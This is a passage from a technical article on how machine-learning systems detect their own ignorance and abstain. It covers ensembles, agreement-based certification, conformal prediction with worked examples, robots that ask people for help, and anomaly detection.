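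A proof from June 2026 supports the complaint about conflicting definitions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0 and a label set by a fair coin toss. A hidden bit, fixed in advance, determines the label of input 1. The training examples contain no information about the hidden bit, so the mutual information for input 1 stays at 1 bit however many the learner collects. One labelled example of input 1 would reduce it to zero.

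All the uncertainty about input 1 is epistemic according to the entropy formula, but none of it is under the common definition, which counts only uncertainty that more training data would remove. To resolve this, Young divides uncertainty into three kinds: noise, ignorance that more data from the same source would reduce, and ignorance that only data from a different source would reduce. A defender of the old definition could reply that "more data" was always meant to include data from other sources. But a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same examples relies on the narrower reading, and it would collect them forever in Young's problem.

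Despite these criticisms, ignorance can be distinguished from noise if one states which observations the system could still make. But the meaning of the two numbers a network outputs to measure them depends on its hypothesis class and source of data.

### The tank classifier

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of data from a single source with an old story. In it, the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well, with so little training data, that the researchers become suspicious. They find that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and that the network has learned to measure brightness.

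The tank story may never have happened. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable and take it from a 1992 retelling by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The details also vary, and in another version the photographs show a forest with and without tanks. A less dramatic but better-sourced case comes from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his own laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The slides for different insects had been made on different days, and the classifier was telling them apart by the size of the air bubbles.

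Taylor and colleagues use the story to define *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means detecting when the training data don't determine how to classify a new input, and asking the user only in those cases. In the story, the system should detect that it has no photographs of Soviet tanks under cloud, and ask whether the user cares about tanks or weather.

A useful question asks about an example to which two concepts give different labels, such as a photograph of an American tank in sunshine. A system that considered only brightness rules could instead ask about borderline cases, such as photographs of medium brightness. The answers might help it place the cut-off more exactly, but it would still have the wrong concept. Enumeration would abstain on the photograph of the tank in sunshine if its hypothesis class contained both a brightness rule and a tank rule. A Bayesian classifier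 could also become uncertain about that photograph, but only if it had what Taylor and colleagues call "the right variables", such as one for how much light levels matter. They add that choosing these variables is very difficult in practice.

An ensemble can fail to detect its own ignorance when all its members learn the same rule. Suppose ten networks learn from the tank photographs, each starting with different weights. Brightness is the simplest feature that separates the two classes, so all ten may come to rely on it. All ten would then classify an American tank in sunshine as Soviet with high confidence. The mutual information would be close to zero, so the system would detect no ignorance. A rule based on the tanks themselves would fit the training photographs just as well, but none of the networks has learned it. Disagreement within an ensemble measures only how much the trained networks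 differ, which can be far less than the variety of rules that fit the data.

Paired answers wouldn't help here either. Two people would give each training photograph the same label, and brightness predicts that label perfectly, so a model could predict the second person's answer without copying the first and still have learned the wrong feature.

A photograph of one American tank in sunshine would rule out the brightness rule, but more photographs from the same two days would not. In Young's terms, only a different source of data can reduce this kind of ignorance.

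Young also shows that ensembles can miss this kind of ignorance even when they learn no misleading feature. In a noisy version of the two-input problem, the hidden bit makes the probability of a "yes" for input 1 either 0.9 or 0.1, so the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks across many instances of the problem, with the hidden bit varying between instances. As training continued, the mutual information calculated from the ensembles fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005. Each network had learned that 0.5 was the best prediction given the data, so the networks agreed just as they would if the outcome really were a fair coin toss.

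Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also be too large. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and gradient descent leaves these at their random starting values. Young proves that doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance among the ensemble's predictions on an unfamiliar input, even with the same data.

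### Requiring every consistent classifier to agree

Checking whether a few trained networks agree can miss rules that none of them learned. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) describes a method that instead calculates what every classifier in an infinite class must predict, and abstains unless they all give the same label.

A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a simpler component, the *head*, assigns labels to embeddings. Khosravani keeps the embeddings fixed and considers all heads that satisfy two conditions. Each head must give every labelled image its correct label by at least a certain *margin*, the score for that label minus the highest score for any other. It must also be *Lipschitz*, meaning that a margin can change by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings.

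Suppose L is 2 and a labelled 7 has a margin of at least 1. For a new image at a distance of 0.3, the margin for "7" is at least 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the margin for any other label is at most −0.4. Every head in the class therefore predicts "7", and so does the system. At a distance of 0.8, the margin for "7" could be as low as −0.6, so some heads might predict another label. The system then abstains unless another labelled image guarantees that all the heads agree.

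The calculation needs only distances to labelled images, so it doesn't have to list the rules, as enumeration does. The system can't certify more answers by treating those it has already certified as new labels. Khosravani proves that adding them leaves the class of heads unchanged, because every head in it already gives those answers.

The method works on a fixed pool of images that is available in advance, and the system may ask for the labels of a few. Khosravani compared ways of choosing which ones. The greedy method repeatedly picks the image whose neighbourhood covers the most images not yet covered. The table gives the largest share of each pool that the system could certify:

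| Pool | Images labelled | Greedy choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10,000 photographs) | 0.5% | 80% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| SVHN (26,032 house-number images) | 0.5% | 78% | 68% |
| SVHN | 5% | 61% | 84% |

Certifying 80% of CIFAR-10 from 50 labels is less surprising given that the network that produced the embeddings had already been trained on the dataset's separate training images. On SVHN, using ten times as many greedily chosen labels reduced the certified share from 78% to 61%. This can happen because new labels also lead to a newly trained head, whose margins and Lipschitz constants define a different class of rules, whereas with enumeration more labels can only remove rules. Within the share of images it could certify, the method's error rate was competitive with that of softmax thresholds, but thresholds could be used to classify more of the pool.

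Khosravani states that the method certifies only that the heads agree. Showing that their prediction is correct requires further assumptions, for instance that the embedding keeps the classes well apart. In the case of the tank photographs, if the embedding mainly encodes brightness, an American tank in sunshine will lie close to the labelled Soviet tanks. Every head in the class will then predict "Soviet", and the system will certify this wrong prediction.

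## Conformal prediction: sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Unlike Khosravani's method, *conformal prediction* can limit its errors without assuming anything about embeddings or rules. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. It mainly requires the examples to be exchangeable (equally probable in every order). If the set has more than one label, or none, the system can abstain.

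Conformal prediction is about ten years older than KWIK. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). An early version, described in *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013; first presented in 1998), modified a support vector machine so that it also measured the evidence for each prediction. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing a book on the subject with Vovk and Gammerman. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007; published in a journal in 2008) is a shorter account, which Li and colleagues cite in their 2011 article on KWIK. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with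 popularising the method in the United States.

### Scores, p-values and sets

A *nonconformity score* measures how unusual an example is compared with earlier examples. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use the distance from an input to the nearest other input with the same label as the score. If the form-reader used this score, an image labelled "7" would get a low score when it closely resembled some 7 in the training set.

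The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, dates from 2002. It keeps some labelled examples out of training as a *calibration set*. Suppose the form-reader has 19 calibration images, with these scores:

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7, 6.2

With n calibration scores and a permitted error rate of ε, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 19 scores and 90% coverage, 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 4.7. The system then tries both labels on each new image and keeps any label whose score is 4.7 or less.

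The *p-value* of a label expresses the same comparison as a fraction. Its numerator is 1 plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own, and its denominator is n + 1. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above ε.

| New image | Score as "1" | Score as "7" | p-value of "1" | p-value of "7" | Set at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed seven | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | {7} |
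| Ambiguous scrawl | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 | {1, 7} |
| Uncrossed seven | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | {7} |
| Corner of a printed table | 9.6 | 8.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Empty |

The training data do not determine the label of the uncrossed seven, but the conformal system still outputs only "7" because the distance it uses puts the image closer to the crossed sevens than to the ones. Another distance could have given "1". At 95% coverage the threshold rises to 6.2, and the set for this image becomes {1, 7}.

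With only 19 calibration scores, the system can't produce informative sets at any coverage above 95%. The threshold would be the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system has to include every label. Informative sets at 99% coverage require at least 99 calibration examples.

### Why the sets contain the true label

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Take the 19 calibration images and one new image, each with its true label. If the 20 examples are exchangeable, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 (ignoring ties). It is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20 = 90%. In that case the true label is in the set. For n calibration examples, the same argument gives a coverage of

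⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (n + 1)

which is at least 1 − ε and less than 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee holds however the system computes its scores, provided that it treats the calibration images and the new image alike. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then useless, because they contain a random selection of labels large enough to reach the chosen coverage. Better scores make the sets smaller.

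The original version, *full conformal prediction*, uses every example for both training and calibration, but has to retrain the model for each candidate label of each new input. Shafer and Vovk describe it in an online setting, where the method receives the true label after each prediction and adds it to the data. With random tie-breaking, each prediction set misses the true label with probability ε, independently of the others.

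Split conformal prediction reuses one calibration set for many predictions, so the misses are not independent. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 19 calibration examples, one set in twenty gives real coverage below about 77%. With 1,000 examples, real coverage is between 88% and 92% about 95% of the time.

Shafer and Vovk add that the stated probability applies only before anyone has seen the set. With two possible labels, a set containing both is certain to be right, and an empty set is certain to be wrong. A system with 95% coverage produces correct sets for about 95% of inputs over the long run, but 19 to 1 are not sensible betting odds for every set once it has been seen.

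### From sets to answers and abstentions

For problems with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use these sets to build a classifier that can abstain. If the set has one label, the system outputs it. If the set has both labels, the system abstains (ambiguity rejection) because it can't rule out either. If the set is empty, the system abstains (novelty rejection) because no label fits well enough. The form-reader would abstain on the scrawl because it is ambiguous and on the table corner because it fits no label.

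These names fit the distance score better than they fit some other scores, such as the commonly used 1 minus the softmax confidence in a label. With two labels, an image's two scores add up to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 or higher never gives an empty set, and a lower threshold never gives a set with both labels. An accurate network might have a threshold of 0.3. A scrawl with confidences of 0.55 and 0.45 would then get an empty set, although it is ambiguous rather than novel. A table corner that the network labels "7" with a confidence of 0.99 would get a set containing only "7".

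A set with both labels doesn't distinguish noise from ignorance either. For a coin known to be fair, a conformal predictor at 95% coverage has to keep outputting {heads, tails}, just as Chow's rule keeps abstaining. The predictor may also output both labels for an easy image if the underlying model is poor.

The 5% error rate is an average over all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The error rate among the answers, the selective risk, follows from splitting the misses by the size of the set:

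ε = 1 × P(empty) + P(error, given a single label) × P(single) + 0 × P(both)

An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does. Rearranging gives

selective risk = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single)

Suppose ε = 0.05, 1% of the sets are empty and 60% have one label. Out of 1,000 images, 50 sets miss the true label. Ten of these are empty, and the 390 sets with both labels contain no misses, so the other 40 misses are among the 600 one-label sets, which count as answers. The selective risk is 40/600, or 6.7%, which is higher than ε. Coverage of 95% therefore does not mean that 95% of the answers are right.

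During use, the system can estimate the error rate of its single-label predictions without knowing any true labels. After n predictions with e empty sets and s single labels, the estimate is (nε − e)/s. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that the estimate becomes noisy at high values of ε, probably because many sets are then empty and few contain a single label.

Raising ε removes labels from the sets, first turning pairs into single labels and later single labels into empty sets. The answer rate therefore rises and then falls, so two values of ε can give the same answer rate with different selective risks. The lower ε is then the better choice. Some answer rates cannot be reached at any ε. On a dataset of chemicals classified by whether they biodegrade, the nearest-neighbour score never gave a single label for more than about 40% of the inputs.

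The formula for the selective risk is exact for the online version. In the split version, the designer has to allow for an unlucky calibration set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the system at a stricter error rate,

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h)

where h is the number of calibration examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real error rate of the sets is then at most ε, so the selective risk is at most (ε − P(empty))/P(single), with both probabilities measured at the stricter setting. (They print ε̃ in the numerator, but their argument supports only ε.) For ε = δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, ε̃ is 0.011, so the system has to aim for 98.9% coverage to guarantee 95%. With fewer than 600 examples, ε̃ is negative and the correction can't be used.

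A designer who wants to fix the selective risk in advance can't use the ordinary conformal method, because accuracy doesn't always rise with the confidence threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a procedure, much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, that tests thresholds on labelled examples.

When there are more than two possible labels, a set can exclude some of them and still contain more than one. If the form-reader had to recognise all ten digits, the set {1, 7} would rule out the other eight. Whether such a set counts as an answer depends on what the user can do with it.

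### How the guarantee compares with KWIK

Conformal prediction and KWIK make almost opposite assumptions:

| | Conformal prediction | KWIK |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Exchangeable | Adversarial |
| True rule | Anything | In the hypothesis class |
| Underlying model | Any | A special learner for each class |
| Errors | Each set misses with probability at most ε | No errors in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ |
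| Abstentions | No limit | At most B over the run |

A conformal predictor's ε is an error rate, whereas a KWIK learner's δ limits the probability of making any errors. Over 10,000 predictions, a conformal predictor with ε = 0.05, or 95% coverage, misses the true label about 500 times. In the online version, where misses are independent, the total would usually be between 456 and 544. A KWIK learner with δ = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of making no errors.

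Conformal prediction can give a similar guarantee, but only for a run of limited length. If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, then by the rank argument, the chance that none of the next 10,000 scores is higher is n/(n + 10,000). A 95% chance of no misses therefore requires 190,000 calibration examples. The threshold would also be so high that many sets would probably contain every label.

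Taylor and colleagues consider both conformal prediction and KWIK learning for systems that should ask a person when their training data don't settle a question. They note that a conformal predictor has to output several labels for ambiguous inputs, or its sets would omit the correct label too often. But they reject conformal prediction for their purposes because exchangeability is only slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, and because 95% coverage isn't enough where a single error could do great harm. They prefer KWIK's guarantee, even though it requires stricter assumptions about the hypothesis class.

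The tank photographs illustrate the first objection. If the calibration photographs come from the same two days as the training photographs, brightness predicts their labels perfectly. The system may then output {Soviet} for an American tank in sunshine. This wouldn't contradict the guarantee, since such a photograph isn't exchangeable with the calibration photographs. An adversary, or a program whose own actions lead it back to the same unusual input, could cause this mistake every time.

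Conformal prediction does better when the hypothesis class is wrong. When the bar has no peacemaker, for example, the KWIK learner keeps wrongly predicting peace. A conformal predictor could compute its scores from the same faulty rules. Its sets would still contain the right outcome at the chosen rate, as long as the nights are exchangeable, because the faulty predictions would produce high scores in the calibration set.

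### When the inputs change

One way to drop exchangeability is to adjust the system whenever it misses too often. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error setting ε with a setting εₜ that changes after each round:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes later sets smaller, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

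The long-run rate of misses then approaches ε on any sequence of data. If the setting falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and the setting rises again. If the setting goes above 1, the set is empty, so it misses and the setting falls. The setting therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It could not stay in this range if misses were much more or less frequent than ε, because their effects would add up. After T rounds, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

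(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the values above and a starting value ε₁ of 0.1, the bound is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much share prices would move, with a target of 90% coverage. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ordinary method failed to cover the share price movements of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each forecast independently had a 10% chance of missing. It also worked well on the other eight stocks.

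*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream. In an extreme case, an adversary makes the system miss whenever its set leaves out any label. The setting drops to about 0 after about 23 misses. From then on, the system outputs every label in roughly nine rounds out of ten and misses in the other. It achieves the guaranteed 90% coverage, but its correct sets are useless because they contain every label. The method also needs to see the true label after every prediction, whereas a KWIK learner needs it only after an abstention.

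A designer who knows how the inputs have changed can restore the original guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers cases where some kinds of input become more common but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Its method weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of input is during use divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

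Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration forms come from writers over 70, but these writers fill in half the forms the system receives in use. Each of their calibration scores gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The threshold is then the weighted quantile of all the scores, with the older writers' scores carrying half the total weight.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective number of calibration examples, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. The usual formula for the effective number, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives only 360 for the 1,000 forms. Gibbs and Candès add that the ratio must be known or very accurately estimated. Weighting also can't make up for missing inputs. If the calibration set contains no American tanks in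 sunshine, there is no score to give a higher weight.

Like ordinary split conformal prediction, the weighted method guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn, with high probability, by running the weighted method at a stricter level. In one of its examples, the likelihood ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for the rest. Because the ratios must average 1, the group can make up only about 0.05% of the calibration data, and by the usual formula the weighting reduces the effective sample size by about a sixth. Older bounds scale with the largest ratio, as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, so they can be far too cautious when a large ratio affects very few inputs.

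### Coverage for each person

Even with exchangeable data, 95% coverage doesn't mean that each person has a 95% chance of a correct set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the doctor could be wrong about all of them and still reach 95% coverage by being right about everyone else.

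Coverage of 95% for every possible input would be better, but earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. If the inputs include a continuous measurement, such as exact weight, probably no earlier patient had precisely the same value as the new one. The data therefore can't rule out that patients with that value respond completely differently. A method that guarantees coverage for them under every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite average length.

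Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect 0.5% of patients, and even if they all fall in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate is only 5%. But intervals with 99.5% coverage may be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to hold for every group of that size, however oddly defined.

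A designer who chooses the groups beforehand can guarantee coverage within each one. The rank argument works within any group that has its own calibration scores, so a hospital could guarantee 95% coverage for men and women separately. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues estimate the selective risk for each group as they do for the whole population. Their estimate doesn't work for groups defined by the true label, because the system can't tell which label each empty set belongs to. Barber and colleagues also give a method for groups of similar patients, and the method's efficiency depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups.

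*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) offers another guarantee that is stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage for every input. It controls a relaxed form of a norm of the miss rate across inputs, which gives high miss rates more weight than an ordinary average does. For k = 2, the norm is the square root of the average squared miss rate. If every patient has a miss rate of 5%, the norm is also 5%. If 5% of patients have a miss rate of 100% and the rest have none, the norm is 22%, although the average is still 5%. A low enough limit on the norm would therefore rule out the doctor who is always wrong about the young, but it wouldn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular patient.

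### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model plan the robot's actions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, as in a multiple-choice test, and the options with high enough probabilities form the prediction set. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the options to a person, who picks one.

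The threshold comes from 400 example situations with known correct actions. If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the set leaves out the correct action, so 85% coverage gives at least 85% successful plans. Ren and colleagues also wanted a 99% probability that this would hold for the calibration set they had drawn. They used the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, which for an 85% target means aiming for about 89% coverage. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a more demanding general correction. With 1,000 examples and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires aiming for 98.9% coverage, while the exact distribution requires 96.1%.

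Many tasks take several steps, and each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one example and score it by the step at which the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. If that step passes the threshold, all the others do too, so the robot can build its sets one step at a time and still have a guarantee for the complete task. New tasks must still come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

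The main comparison was with a method called Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level. In the experiments with real robots, Ren and colleagues tuned it to match KnowNo's rate of successful plans in simulation:

| Task and method | Target | Successful plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
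| Sorting toy food, Simple Set | Tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | Tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo succeeded about as often as Simple Set while asking for help less often, by 14 percentage points on both tasks. It still needed help at least once in 92% of trials on the multi-step sorting task. Coverage does not limit how often a system abstains, and a system with a weaker model abstains more. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked for help on 86% of the kitchen tasks.

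In the kitchen, only 76% of tasks succeeded, although the target was 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, so a camera system that misses the metal bowl can cause a failure that the calibration doesn't account for. An 85% target permits 15 failures in 100 tasks, and fetching the wrong drink counts the same as putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

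## Anomaly detection: abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

The conformal form-reader abstained on the corner of a printed table because neither label fitted it. An anomaly detector can do the same without checking whether any label fits. It gives each input x a score s(x) for how unusual x is compared with the training data, and the system abstains if the score is above a threshold.

In the simplest design, which Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, the detector filters inputs before they reach the predictor. It works with any predictor, including one already in use, and saves computation because the predictor does not run on the inputs it rejects. But because the detector uses no information about the predictor, it also rejects unusual inputs that the predictor would have got right.

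In 2008 Li and colleagues named anomaly detection as a possible use of KWIK, because it also requires some reasoning about whether earlier examples make a new input predictable. Most anomaly detectors instead measure how closely the new input resembles the earlier ones.

Anomaly detection is closely related to *out-of-distribution detection*, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines as identifying inputs from a different distribution than the training data. An anomaly may also be a rare input from the same distribution. A different distribution may contain the same classes, as when a system trained on handwritten digits receives typed ones, or new classes, as when it receives letters.

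### How detectors score an input

The oldest scores measure distance. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, give the example of a detector that knows two species of iris by the lengths of their sepals and petals. A third species, with much shorter petals, lies far from both and is easy to spot. For images, detectors usually measure distance between a network's embeddings, since distances between raw pixels mean little. The *Mahalanobis* score also takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

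s(x) = the smallest value, over the classes k, of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here z is the embedding of x, μₖ is the average embedding of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, the score is found by measuring each feature's difference from the class average in standard deviations, squaring it, and adding the results. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.1. An image that differs from the nearest class average only in the first feature, by 2, scores 1, while one that differs only in the second, by 0.5, scores 25.

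Density scores come from a probability model p(x) of the training inputs, and the system abstains where p(x) is low.

The third kind of score uses the classifier's own outputs. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the standard baseline, which treats an input as unfamiliar if its largest softmax probability is low. A common variant uses the largest *logit*, the raw output before the softmax. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 9 and 2 give the same top probability as logits of 3 and −4, about 0.999, even though the largest logit is 9 for one input and 3 for the other.

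Researchers usually compare anomaly scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unpredictable ones

An input can be unlike anything seen before and still have a predictable label. In the navigation problem, one trip on the middle path showed that the edge [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and the edge [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Suppose the map gains an edge with the vector [100, 100, 100]. Its distance from the nearest vector seen so far is about 171, so a distance detector would abstain. But the cost is a linear function of the vector, and this vector is 100 times [1, 1, 1], so the edge must cost 300 under any weights that fit the observed costs.

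The edge [1, 1, 2] is the opposite case. It is only 1 away from [1, 1, 1], so the same detector might well accept it, but its cost is 3 + w₃ and the observations don't limit w₃. A KWIK learner would predict the cost of the first edge and abstain on the second.

The KWIK learner's answer of 300 is right only if costs are linear. If long roads had a discount, the true rule would be outside the hypothesis class, and the anomaly detector would prevent an error by abstaining. An anomaly detector needs no hypothesis class, so it can still help when the learner's class is wrong. For the same reason, it can't find the inputs on which the remaining rules disagree, such as the uncrossed seven.

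Dietterich's lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) list four threats to a classifier: ambiguous inputs near a boundary, noisy labels, regions with little training data, and classes absent from training. An anomaly score is suited only to the last two.

*Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post, proposes to penalise a classifier for the share of the input space it assigns to known classes, so that most of the space defaults to "unknown". The post reports no experiments, and it concedes that sampling the space of images well enough to measure this share is intractable. (It also wrongly states that KWIK assumes i.i.d. data.)

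### High densities for the wrong images

Density looks like the most principled score, but it can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with Glow, a neural network that computes an exact density for every image. They trained Glow on one collection of images and compared its densities for new images from that collection and from a different one. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

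| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on. The average gap was about 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for an image with 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 × 3). A system that abstained on low-density images would therefore have rejected the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

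Two other types of model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't help. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of giving the photographs a higher density. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to pixel statistics. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. Using an approximate formula for a simplified version of Glow, they predict that the less varied collection will get the higher density whatever the model's parameters. As a check, they moved the pixels of both collections towards mid-grey, and the densities rose.

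In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be unlike any sample. For example, a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away, because each dimension adds a little to the distance. A flat grey image may be like the point at the centre.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) disputes such explanations and attributes the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. If this is right, a sufficiently accurate model would give house numbers a low density.

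Even a perfect density model need not be the best detector. Li, Lu and colleagues consider familiar inputs from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the true density of familiar inputs, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, and using that density to detect anomalies gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92, but a designer would have to know which side the anomalies are on. Density also depends on how the input is measured. If a number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere in that range, but its square has a much higher density near 0.

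### Detecting a lack of familiar features

Scores based on a classifier's outputs often work better than distance or density. To explain this, Dietterich and Guyer propose the *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that these scores mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. During training, a network learns to detect features that distinguish the known classes, and each logit is a weighted sum of those features. In their account, an object of a new class activates fewer of these features, so its largest logit is low.

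In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six classes activated about ten features above a certain level, and images of the other four classes activated about six features. In another experiment, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 photographs of new kinds of object, features that normally indicate a known object accounted for nearly all the variation in the anomaly score.

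They also derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't select the features relevant to each class. The AUROCs for detecting new classes support this:

| Images | Largest logit | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
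| ImageNet, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

Other researchers had already reported poor results for the Mahalanobis score, so this was an easy test. The second prediction was that hiding part of a familiar object would make it look new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing. The third was that training on additional classes would help by teaching the network more features. Adding 80 classes raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.757 to 0.886, though the extra training might also have helped for other reasons.

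If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should miss unfamiliar objects that appear beside familiar ones. A photograph of a bus beside a hoverboard contains all the features of a bus, so the largest logit is high and the detector misses the hoverboard. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately.

### Testing detectors on the classifier's errors

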